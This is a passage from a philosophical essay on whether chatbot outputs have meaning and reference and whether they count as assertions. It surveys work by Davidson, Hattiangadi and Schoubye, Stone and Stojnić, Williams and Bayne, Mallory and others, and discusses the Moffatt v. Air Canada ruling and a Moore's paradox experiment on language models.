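The rival reading resembles an older puzzle about human speakers. Quine's linguist hears "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean something furry or something with four legs, but the linguist can exclude these by watching how people use it around cats and tables. Other candidates, such as undetached rabbit parts, are harder to exclude, because a speaker who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

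Hilary Putnam later showed how general the problem is. Suppose we reinterpret someone's words so that "Madrid" refers to Lima and "Lima" refers to Madrid, and so that every description applies to each city exactly when it used to apply to the other. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is now about Lima, but "is the capital of Spain" applies to Lima if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its old truth condition. We therefore could not rule out the reinterpretation using any record of which sentences the speaker accepts.

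Davidson accepted this indeterminacy of reference and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different ways. Whether or not he was right to accept it, the indeterminacy gives no special reason to doubt language models, because it applies equally to people. It also does not change truth conditions. The rival reading is a more serious threat because it changes when the Madrid sentence is true.

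Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which truth conditions might change as well. They imagine that the people who write the training texts speak English*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and that their texts have the same statistics as ours. A model trained on these texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to something that accompanies what makes text intelligible.

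The example requires a world unlike ours. Suppose English* is English with "left" and "right" swapped. If most of its speakers were right-handed, as most people are in our world, they would write "Most people are left-handed", and the statistics of their text would differ from ours. For the statistics to match, most of them would have to use their left hands. Models trained on English and English* would then be identical, but they would have learned from communities with different facts to write about. Two indistinguishable photographs can show different people if each is of a different twin. Perhaps the meaning of a model's words likewise depends partly on where they came from.

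### Two speakers and a shared object

Davidson came to think that watching a single speaker isn't enough to find out what her words are about. Verheggen (2017) explains the problem he saw in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*. When someone says "table", the causes of her utterance include the table, its surface, its colour, the light it reflects and the stimulation of her eyes. All of these are typical causes, so an interpreter can't tell which one the word is about by looking for its typical cause.

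Davidson's solution, triangulation, adds a second speaker. Two people respond to something around them and also to each other's responses. If they are both responding to a table, the causes of their responses meet at the table, not at either person's eyes. In Davidson's words, "without a second creature responding to the first, there can be no answer". He thought that the words of a person who had always been alone would not be about anything, not just that she couldn't find out what they were about.

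A chatbot's answer about Madrid also has a chain of causes, from the city to the people who wrote about it, to their texts, and then to tokens. On the ordinary reading the answer is about the city, and on the rival reading it is about the texts, so triangulation might decide between them.

In a typed conversation, the user and the chatbot respond to each other, but the conversation is all that both of them receive. Images can add an object to which both respond. Suppose a user photographs a bowl on her kitchen table and asks what is in it. The chatbot answers "lemons", and she replies that one of them is a lime and photographs the bowl from the other side. The same fruit now causes both her words and, through the camera, the chatbot's, even though the two photographs share almost no pixels. Tools can also provide a shared object, as when a programmer and a coding agent edit the same file,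 run the same tests and comment on each other's changes.

This would probably not satisfy Davidson. He thought that having a language requires a concept of objectivity, roughly a grasp of the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be. A chatbot that agreed the fruit was a lime whenever a user said so would be responding to the user rather than to the fruit. This is a reason to test chatbots with users who are sometimes wrong, but it does not show that chatbots must fail.

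Triangulation may also settle less than Davidson hoped. Two people who look at a lemon are both responding to its yellow surface as well, so adding a second person rules out eyes and pixels more clearly than it rules out surfaces as what "lemon" refers to. They can settle this by talking, for example by agreeing that a peeled lemon is still a lemon, but only if they already have a language. Verheggen accepts that Davidson therefore doesn't explain meaning in terms of anything more basic.

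In any case, most words never go through triangulation. A chatbot hasn't triangulated on Madrid with anyone, but neither have most people who know that it is the capital of Spain.

### Borrowed reference

People who have never been near Madrid can still talk about it because they learned its name from others. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think the same could be true of language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example of theirs in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her maths teacher. Gödel proved the result, so what she says is false. But she still refers to Peano, although the one thing she believes about him is wrong.

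Cases like this support externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Lucy defers to the people she learned the name from, so when she uses it, it refers to whatever it refers to when they use it. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model's inputs are also words that people have used to refer to things, and argue that this history can give the model's words their reference.

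If they are right, the rival reading is wrong whatever the model scores on the test. The people who wrote about Spain's capital were mostly writing about Spain, not about texts, and their words keep that meaning when a chatbot outputs them. An interpretationist can count this history as evidence, as Lewis did when he wondered whether it had been a mistake to interpret Karl as if he were the only one of his kind.

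But deference may require an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke noted that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. He concluded that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be very slight, perhaps only an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that a model can't have it.

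Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a general intention like this is too weak, because many words have several meanings and many names have several bearers. They raise this problem for a proposal in an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever that a system's word can refer to the main source of the information the system received with it. Suppose a chatbot has one vector, or list of numbers, for "Muhammad", and the main source of its information is a famous boxer. On this proposal, when the chatbot tells another Muhammad his credit score, it is talking about the boxer.

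That would be absurd, but it follows only if the network treats every occurrence of a name alike, and transformers don't. Stone and Stojnić explain that a transformer recalculates the vector for each occurrence of a word according to its context. A bank customer's name can therefore end up with a quite different vector from a boxer's name, even if both began with the same one.

Another limit of deference is that it settles what words mean but not what anyone believes. Lucy may have no idea what the incompleteness of arithmetic is. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence could be about Spain while its belief, if it had one, was about texts. To find out what it believes, an interpreter still needs evidence such as its answers about the cups and Toledo. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) compares five standard positions on whether the models' words have meaning and concludes that both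 internal and external causes ground the words' reference. This seems sensible, since neither kind of evidence is enough to answer every question about a speaker.

### Names that a model invents

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a case that inherited meaning doesn't seem to cover. They first defend the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that swapped names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copies real names and reliably keeps the sentence's structure.

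They then asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody had used it for him before. A second example is even harder to explain by inheritance. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have referred to those parts earlier, because the picture didn't exist.

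Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways in which people might give such names their reference.

- The people who rated the model's answers in training might do it. But models that never had this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The model's creators might do it, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred.
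- The user who wrote the prompt might do it. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance.
- The reader might do it. But suppose frogs evolved to croak only on nights before a rainy day, with a sound like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frogs, yet the croak wouldn't be a word.

Interpretationism gives a simpler account of how names invented by a language model could refer. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. Interpretationists can credit a model with this intention, and the theory then applies to the model as it does to people. Lederman and Mahowald regard invented names as only some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. They also have some sympathy for the alternative that most of a model's text is meaningful but its invented names don't refer.

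Whether the intention explains GPT-4's behaviour depends on what else GPT-4 does. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. An interpreter could ask GPT-4 who Marion Starlight really was and regenerate the reply several times. If the model always named Robespierre, it would make sense to say it had meant him. If it sometimes named Saint-Just, it would be like the chatbot in the game of twenty questions that hasn't settled on an object, and "Marion Starlight" would have had no definite reference when it first appeared.

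Stone and Stojnić deny that the intention matters. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and gives the same facts about Marion Starlight, but who means to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the time, and has misremembered his life. In their view, the friend's text is still about Robespierre, because the facts fit him.

It seems at least as natural to say that the friend told us false things about Barras, just as Lucy said something false about Peano. Stone and Stojnić can reply that "Peano" already had a bearer, whereas only the text connects "Marion Starlight" to anyone. But even if they are right about the friend, she intended to name somebody, so their example shows only that a name can fail to refer to the person its user intended, not that it can refer when nobody intended to name anything.

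### Meaning without attitudes

Stone and Stojnić's wider aim is to show that words have their conventional meanings whatever the speaker intends. If so, an interpreter doesn't need charity to find out what a chatbot's sentences mean. The sentences would still be meaningful even if all of them were false.

Stone and Stojnić argue from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead, has said something false and loses the point. She didn't intend to say "rats", but she did say it, and the word kept its usual meaning. In their view, which word a speaker produces depends on which entry in her mental dictionary speech production selects, and on the history connecting that entry to other people's use of the word.

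They think language models meet this condition. "Racket" is two words in English, one for sports equipment and one for noise. During training, the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those for "racket" near "din" and "awful", and the network can then select one word or the other. The network needn't intend to follow the conventions of English. A chess computer doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess either, and we still count its outputs as moves.

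Sentences that depend on context are the hardest for this view. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Phil because of what he did, or that she poked Stanley as well. Many philosophers say the speaker's intention decides which meaning is right, but Stone and Stojnić say linguistic rules do. If the second half describes a result of the first, "him" is Phil, and if it describes a parallel event, "him" is Stanley. As evidence that these are rules, they cite a sentence that readers find odd: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." If readers looked only for the most sensible meaning, they would take "her" to be Thatcher. Instead they think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan.

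This only moves the problem, because something still has to determine whether the sentence about Liz describes a result or a parallel, and the words are the same in both cases. Stone and Stojnić could answer, as they do for "racket", that it depends on which structure the system selected when it produced the sentence. To check this for a language model, researchers would need to find such structures inside the network. Without that evidence, some of a chatbot's pronouns may have no definite reference, though this would hardly affect "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

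Grindrod also explains the meaning of a model's words without attributing intentions to it. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to start with theories of how mental states come to be about things. On one popular theory, a frog's perception can represent flies because evolution shaped the frog to catch them. A model trained only to predict text has no such function directed at the world, and Grindrod doubts that later training on human feedback could give it one, since he regards that training as a relatively minor addition. This description fit models better in 2024 than it does now, because developers now train them extensively to solve problems with checkable answers.

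He would rather start with theories of how words get their meaning, and he adapts two of them. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the named person directly and can add information about him, and consumers, who rely on the producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Ruth Millikan compares words to tools that people keep copying because they are useful to speakers and hearers. A word gets its meaning from the history of this copying, not from what the latest speaker has in mind. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand isn't part of that history, whereas a model reproduces words because of how people have used them.

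The best objection comes from Evans himself, who required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Without such an intention, it is unclear what makes a chatbot's "Aristotle" refer to the philosopher and not the shipowner Aristotle Onassis. Grindrod's reply draws on Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that later events can help fix what a word referred to. If the conversation turns to logic, the chatbot was talking about the philosopher. The user's question will often have settled this already, and if neither the question nor the later conversation does, the name's reference may be indefinite. Grindrod admits that words such as "that" need much more work.

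### Meaning only with intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw the opposite conclusion from ambiguity. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing it is the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although her listeners could interpret her as saying something true by taking "bat" to mean a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention determines what she said. They extend this to all words, since any mark or sound could have meant something else. They think that language models lack the necessary intentions and that the models' outputs therefore mean nothing.

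On this view, charity can't fix the truth conditions of a chatbot's sentences, because the sentences have no meaning for an interpreter to discover. A chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal" hasn't referred to the animal. Readers give the sentence an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, an idea close to Fintan Mallory's fictionalism about chatbots. They can still gain knowledge from the sentence, because they choose the meaning from which they can learn the most.

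Sita's case doesn't refute Stone and Stojnić, who can say that she selected the word for the animal, but it does raise the question of what an intention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that her intention to talk about the animal consists in the fact that her concept of the animal led her to speak. On their view, an intention doesn't require conscious planning. They deny that a language model could have anything similar, because it stores "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means.

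The word "bat" has the same vector for both kinds of bat only at the start of the network. In later layers the vectors differ, and researchers have found good evidence that language models distinguish fine shades of word meaning this way. If one of these later vectors leads the model to output "bat", the model comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that vectors are just numbers and fit many interpretations. A circuit that computes "and" might stand for statements being true or for lights being on, and a transformer can process the brain activity of a fish as easily as English. But the neurons in Sita's head also fit many interpretations when considered in isolation. Presumably they concern bats because of her history and her dealings with the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain why a model's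 history, which includes millions of sentences about bats, is irrelevant. An interpretationist will add that they can't assume models lack intentions, because the dispute is partly about whether the best interpretation includes intentions.

### Contents unlike ours

Cappelen and Dever raise the separate worry that an AI system might have contents that no human language can express. Suppose life expectancy is falling somewhere and nobody knows why. A system searches medical, weather and traffic data and identifies a crucial factor that affects certain patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could easily name, or it might be something that cuts across all our categories. Cappelen and Dever even suggest that a system like GPT-3 could use English sentences to express contents that have no truth conditions, such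 as complicated constraints on probabilities.

They mention some suggestive evidence from inside a network. Researchers used GPT-4 to describe the individual units of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and got good descriptions for only a small fraction of them. GPT-4 tentatively labelled one unit as truth, skin or sun. The label may reflect an odd mixture of human concepts or a concept that people don't have. It may also mean little, because one unit often serves several concepts.

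A follower of Davidson will ask how we could know that a system had such contents. On this view, our evidence that something is a language is that we can interpret it, so if no interpretation works, we have no reason to think it means anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that interpretation could fail for two reasons other than a lack of meaning. We might see that a system sorts things intelligently but have no concept that matches its way of sorting. Or the system might lack the beliefs and desires that radical interpretation looks for.

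The first reply is convincing within limits. If a system predicted far better than chance which patients would fall ill, we would have good evidence that it was tracking something, even if we couldn't say what. We could then start using a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever it was tracking. Cappelen and Dever call this integration. They warn that if "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", we have learned a label and not the concept. They also propose bridging, which means finding one of our own contents that plays a similar role. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", for instance, but someone who treats one as the other will understand most of what matters. Either method would make the alien content partly accessible to us.

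Cappelen and Dever's second reply is harder for an interpretationist to answer, because a system without beliefs or desires gives her nothing to interpret. The reply matters less for the chatbots they discuss in the rest of their book, since they attribute beliefs and desires to those. They don't think the possibility of alien contents casts doubt on ordinary answers about capital cities.

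## What assertion requires beyond meaning and belief

A pupil who reads "Madrid is the capital of Spain" off a worksheet may believe the sentence without asserting it. The same is true of someone who supposes it for the sake of argument, or says it in a pompous voice to mock a teacher.

One user asks a chatbot for ten sentences to practise handwriting, another asks for a line for a tour guide in a play, and a third asks what the capital of Spain is. All three may get "Madrid is the capital of Spain." An interpreter who knows what the sentence means and what the chatbot believes can't tell from that alone which of the three outputs, if any, are assertions.

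### Davidson's actor

Frege's logical notation had a special mark for contents that he was asserting rather than merely considering. Ordinary languages have no such mark, and Davidson argued in *Communication and Convention* (1984) that no mark could establish that a speaker is making an assertion. He imagines an actor whose script has him shout "Fire!", insist that he means it, and point to the smoke. Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre, and the actor shouts the same things at the audience in vain. A word that meant "this is an assertion" wouldn't help him, because the playwright could have put that in the script as well.

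Davidson accepted that someone who asserts a claim represents herself as believing it. But he denied that any convention could establish that she is doing so, since liars, jokers and actors would all use it. The same goes for chatbots. If a company made its chatbot print all its assertions in green, a user could ask for a story about a chatbot that prints lies in green, and the company's chatbot could then print green text without asserting it.

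Whether an utterance is an assertion doesn't depend only on the speaker's state of mind. A witness under oath makes assertions when she testifies, even if she privately regards the trial as a farce, because the court makes her answerable for what she says. An actor who speaks the same oath in a courtroom drama isn't bound by it, so the words alone don't explain the difference either.

### Four accounts of assertion

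Philosophers disagree about what a speaker adds when she asserts something, and so about what a chatbot would need.

| Account | What someone does in asserting that Madrid is the capital | What a chatbot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing belief | She presents herself as believing it. | Beliefs, and some control over whether its words match them |
| Intending an effect | She tries to get her hearer to believe it, and makes this intention plain. | Intentions about what the user believes |
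| Following a norm | She makes a move that is proper only if, for example, she knows it. | Something that brings it under the norm |
| Undertaking commitment | She takes responsibility for the claim. | The standing to owe someone reasons for it |

The first account is the easiest for a chatbot that already has beliefs to satisfy. Liars assert things they don't believe, so the account can't require speakers to believe what they assert, but it can require that they be able to choose between saying what they believe and saying something else. A chatbot that marks "Barcelona" correct in a pub quiz while "believing" that the answer is Madrid seems to have some of this ability.

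On the third account, false answers don't show that a chatbot fails to assert. Timothy Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows. A person who asserts something without knowing it breaks this rule, but only because the rule applies to her. A careless chess player can make an illegal move, but a pigeon that knocks over a bishop can't, because the rules of chess don't apply to it. The difficulty is explaining why the rule for assertion would apply to a chatbot.

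Robert Brandom developed the fourth account. In his view, someone who asserts a claim takes on responsibility for justifying it. She also licenses others to repeat it and to refer doubters back to her. A user who repeats a chatbot's answer can refer a doubtful colleague to the chatbot, which will usually produce reasons, but it is less clear that the chatbot has an obligation to anyone to provide them.

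An interpretationist can treat the first two accounts as part of her usual work, because they concern beliefs and intentions. The other two may also involve other people. For example, nobody becomes a club's treasurer just by having the right beliefs and intentions, because the members have to elect her. If asserting also depends on a status that others grant, even a complete interpretation of a chatbot's mind could fail to settle whether it asserts anything.

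### Whether a chatbot can intend to tell anyone anything

Williams and Bayne count Reto Gubelmann among the philosophers who think chatbots can't assert because they lack intentions. Gubelmann starts from the idea that speaking is acting, and acting is pursuing a goal. If a tortoise happened to leave tracks on a beach that spelled out the answer to a walker's problems, it wouldn't have told her what to do. A chatbot is far more likely to give good advice, but Gubelmann thinks this makes no difference if the chatbot has no goal in giving it.

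Gubelmann draws on Kant's distinction between organisms and mechanisms to deny that language models have goals. Even a simple organism keeps itself going, whereas a mechanism has only the purposes its makers gave it. He concludes that "artificial speaker" may be a contradiction in terms, since a model that acquired its own goals would no longer be a mere artefact. He leaves open the possibility that today's models are a first step towards non-biological organisms.

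The tortoise's tracks fit the walker's problem by coincidence. A chatbot's advice changes when the problem does, and a coding agent whose first repair fails will try another. An interpretationist therefore has a reason to attribute goals to these systems that she doesn't have for the tortoise. Kant's distinction doesn't remove this reason. A cactus maintains itself but doesn't speak, so self-maintenance isn't sufficient for speech, and Gubelmann needs a separate argument that it is necessary.

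Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, takes no position on whether models have intentions in general. He argues that they can't have the particular kind that assertion requires. On an analysis that goes back to Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, someone who asserts that it is raining intends her hearer to believe this by recognising that very intention. Leaving a wet umbrella where a friend will see it might produce the same belief, but it isn't telling her. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

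1. To intend that a hearer recognise an intention and form a belief, a speaker needs the concepts of intention and belief.
2. To have these concepts is to grasp a theory of what causes such states and what they cause.
3. Nobody can learn about causes from statistical associations alone, without some causal assumptions to start with.
4. Language models learn only from statistical associations, and start with no such assumptions.
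5. So language models can't have the intentions that assertion requires.

The third and fourth steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. When the local church had prayed for rain within the past month, the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher than when it hadn't. The researchers who studied the records don't think prayer caused rain. Droughts in that region led people to pray and also tended to be followed by rain. But the association between prayer and rain is compatible with either explanation.

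Tiehen mostly takes Pearl's view for granted, and notes that others dispute it. The fourth step is the weakest. A model's training text contains statements about causes as well as records like those from Murcia, and a model could learn from those statements much as a student does. Coding agents also change a program, run it and see what happens, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The first step may also set too high a standard for people. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often keep track of their hearers in cruder ways than by reasoning about what those hearers think.

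### Having something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose that to be subject to the norms of assertion, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and those it talks to must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement. Models trained further to give correct or well-supported answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

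A sanction here is mainly a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for it:

- Hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since people do keep track of which ones they can trust. Some may also meet the second, because human ratings during training shape how they later answer. Butlin and Viebahn argue for the third condition by describing a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that its users have sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots are in the same position, because chatbots have no interests and so nothing can be bad for them.

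Butlin and Viebahn can answer the objection that a dying woman makes an assertion when she says where she hid the money, although she won't live to suffer any loss of trust. Their requirement concerns the capacity to assert, and she is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad.

The third condition is harder to apply to a system whose behaviour we explain by its goals. If an interpreter takes a coding agent to want its repairs included in a program, then a user who stops trusting the agent and rejects its changes frustrates that desire. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some property of itself or its surroundings. They don't give a full account of interests, so it is unclear whether the agent's apparent desire is enough. An interpretationist like Goldstein might say that it is, while someone who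 thinks the agent has only quasi-desires could deny it.

What counts as the speaker also matters for sanctions. Ratings during training change the weights and so affect every later conversation, while a user who loses trust halfway through a conversation affects only that conversation. If each conversation is a separate speaker, most of the sanctions that shaped its answers were applied to something other than that speaker.

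### The argument from respect

Mahrad Almotahari reaches a similar verdict in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* by asking what users owe to chatbots. He uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech by which people pass on knowledge in a joint inquiry, and describes what happens when such speech goes well.

A cooperative speaker takes her hearer's goal properly into account when deciding what to say, and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this discursive respect. He imagines asking a stranger who looks lost at a station whether he needs help. When the stranger says yes and starts to explain, Almotahari cuts him off, says he was only curious and wishes him luck. That would be rude, and would also show that Almotahari didn't understand how conversations work.

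Almotahari argues that conversation is a joint project, so fairness requires each side to return the respect it receives. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is answering your question, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have had to return it. On this view, the chatbot therefore can't be cooperative in the relevant sense, and so can't assert anything.

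An enthusiast might reply that chatbots have a "quasi-respect" that plays the same role as respect. Almotahari answers that anything playing that role would also create an obligation to return it. But respect has two roles in his argument. It explains how a hearer comes to know things, because the speaker tries to give her relevant and true information, and it gives the speaker a claim to fair treatment. A chatbot might fill the first role without the second. If a user mentions a lunch appointment in Toledo and asks about trains from Madrid, a chatbot that leaves out the afternoon trains is taking account of her goal, whether or not she would wrong it by closing the tab.

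Almotahari's explanation of why we owe chatbots nothing widens this gap. He suggests that disrespect can't harm them, because it can't make them feel small or threaten how they see themselves. That concerns their vulnerability and doesn't show that they lack the disposition to take a user's goal into account. His more direct argument is that language models make things up because their training aims at plausible text, with no regard for truth. This argument doesn't need the premise about tabs, but it depends on how developers train a particular model, and many developers now reward correct answers.

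### Something between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne take the objections seriously but don't think they justify a flat denial that chatbots make assertions. Besides producing sentences that look like assertions, chatbots seem to ask questions, give warnings, quote and tell stories. People who worry about false answers also worry much less when the user has asked for fiction. It is natural to describe these differences as differences between speech acts.

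They propose that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, and compare assertion with walking. An infant who manages a few unsteady steps is a borderline case of a walker. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" may only partly understand her words, has a limited grasp of other minds, and isn't answerable as an adult would be, although she can learn from correction.

Williams and Bayne then apply this to the objections one by one. A text-only model may partially understand "red", as a blind person can, through the word's connections with other words. Truth probes suggest that models have states somewhat like beliefs. For intentions, they cite Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that represent tasks such as translating into Spanish or finding an antonym, and who could start or interrupt a task by altering these states. Williams and Bayne think such states may play part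 of the role of intentions. On sanctions, Butlin and Viebahn found two conditions arguably met and one not, and Williams and Bayne take this to be what we should expect of a proto-asserter.

The self-correcting thermometer meets the same two conditions, so the category may be too wide. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer can't defend its readings, switch to telling a story or understand what it displays. They say that if engineers added these abilities, it would be less obvious that the thermometer fell short even of proto-assertion.

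Whether Williams and Bayne's proposal works depends on whether assertion comes in degrees, like a child's ability to walk, or is all-or-nothing, like a contract. A contract that only one of two parties has signed is not slightly binding. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel think that speech acts are also all-or-nothing. Williams and Bayne have good evidence that the abilities behind assertion come in degrees, and responsibility seems to grow gradually in children as well. But their proposal gives little help to a user who has relied on a false answer and wants to know whether anyone is responsible for it.

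### Asserting on someone else's behalf

The company may be answerable for what its chatbot says, because the chatbot speaks on its behalf. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. When she asks for it, her father is the one making the request. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses whatever the system outputs, so the department is the one telling drivers they owe money. This account doesn't require attributing beliefs, intentions or interests to the system.

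This fits the police better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot. No employee has decided what the chatbot should tell a user about Paul Barras or a rare disease, and its developer typically doesn't endorse everything it outputs. Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma, which Williams and Bayne adopt. A proxy who only reads out a script doesn't assert anything herself. A spokeswoman who chooses her own words does make an assertion about what her employer thinks, but she needs all the abilities that proxy assertion was supposed to make unnecessary. A chatbot that composes its own answers looks more like the spokeswoman.

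Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different problem. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that adapts to its owner over months. It tells her that a film starts at 8 pm, which is true in Hong Kong, but she is in Amsterdam. She could complain to Amazon if she had ordered chocolate and received socks, but Löhr thinks she can't reasonably blame Amazon for the wrong film time, because it sold her a product that has to learn and nobody at the company controlled or could have predicted this answer.

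Löhr argues that assertions create obligations to particular people. A man who tells his neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays is responsible to her, not to the public at large, for whether this is true. When Alexa gives the wrong time, its owner can find nobody who is responsible to her in this way. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. We can either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or deny that they speak at all, which leaves us without words for what they do.

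Both parts of the argument are open to doubt. A firm that lets a trainee advise customers can't disown her advice on the grounds that she is still learning, so it isn't obvious that Amazon can. We also use verbs of speech for many things that don't speak, as in Almotahari's example of people saying that the printer "says" the ink is low. People understand that message without inferring that the printer has obligations.

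In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered who was responsible for a chatbot's false statement. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision establishes who has to compensate the customer, but it doesn't settle who made the assertion, because one party can be liable for what another did, as a dog's owner can be when the dog bites someone.

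### Make-believe

Mallory's account in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) involves no real assertion by the chatbot or its maker. Mallory argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. Children who play "the floor is lava" don't believe the carpet will burn them. The carpet is a prop, and its actual position determines where players can safely stand in the game. A chatbot's text is likewise a prop, and the speaker is a fictional character.

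Mallory's main example is ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, began a conversation with it and asked him to leave the room. He thought such programs could induce delusions in ordinary people. Mallory finds this implausible. If the secretary had believed the program was a person, she should have thought she was meeting a new form of life, and perhaps worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a fiction and wanted privacy, like a theatregoer who weeps for a character without believing that anyone has died.

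People can learn from such games. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where the town is. A pocket calculator doesn't know arithmetic, yet we pretend to ask it questions and rely on its "answers" because its display reliably matches the correct results. On Mallory's view, chatbots differ from calculators in being more convincing props, and how far we should trust one depends on how it works.

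Williams and Bayne object that this makes the difference too small, since a chatbot has more of the abilities that speakers have than a calculator does. Mallory's choice between delusion and make-believe also leaves out another explanation. A passenger who reads "Toledo 11:15" on a departure board needn't believe or pretend that the board is talking to her. She understands the words and has reason to think the board is accurate. Many people may read a chatbot's answer about Madrid in the same way.

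Fictionalism about assertion also allows the outputs to be meaningful, although both Mallory and Hattiangadi & Schoubye think they are meaningless. Someone who agrees with Stone and Stojnić that the Madrid sentence has its ordinary meaning can still say that the user only imagines that someone asserts it. This weaker view explains why the sentence can be plainly true or false, and why users feel that somebody has told them something.

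### Moore's paradox as a test

If asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, a system that understands assertion should be able to explain why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. An October 2026 experiment by Zheng and colleagues tests whether models judge such sentences by reasoning about the speaker.

The study used 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning first. Overall, the models found "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less sensible than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay", and more sensible than the contradiction "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the paradoxical sentence did not make the models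 in any family more likely to accept it on average.

Having the speaker, Robin, read the first half from a worksheet made them more willing. The control sentences showed that the worksheet story didn't make every sentence, or every paradoxical sentence, more acceptable.

A listener could reach these verdicts by asking what state of mind would lead someone to say such a thing. Zheng and colleagues express this idea with a standard model of communication:

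P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

A situation is a likely explanation of what Robin said if it was likely to begin with and she would probably say that sentence in it. To test this, they had the models suggest reasons why Robin might say various things, and sorted the suggestions into 12 situations. Each model then did two separate tasks using 50 of the propositions. In the speaker task, it rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In the listener task, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

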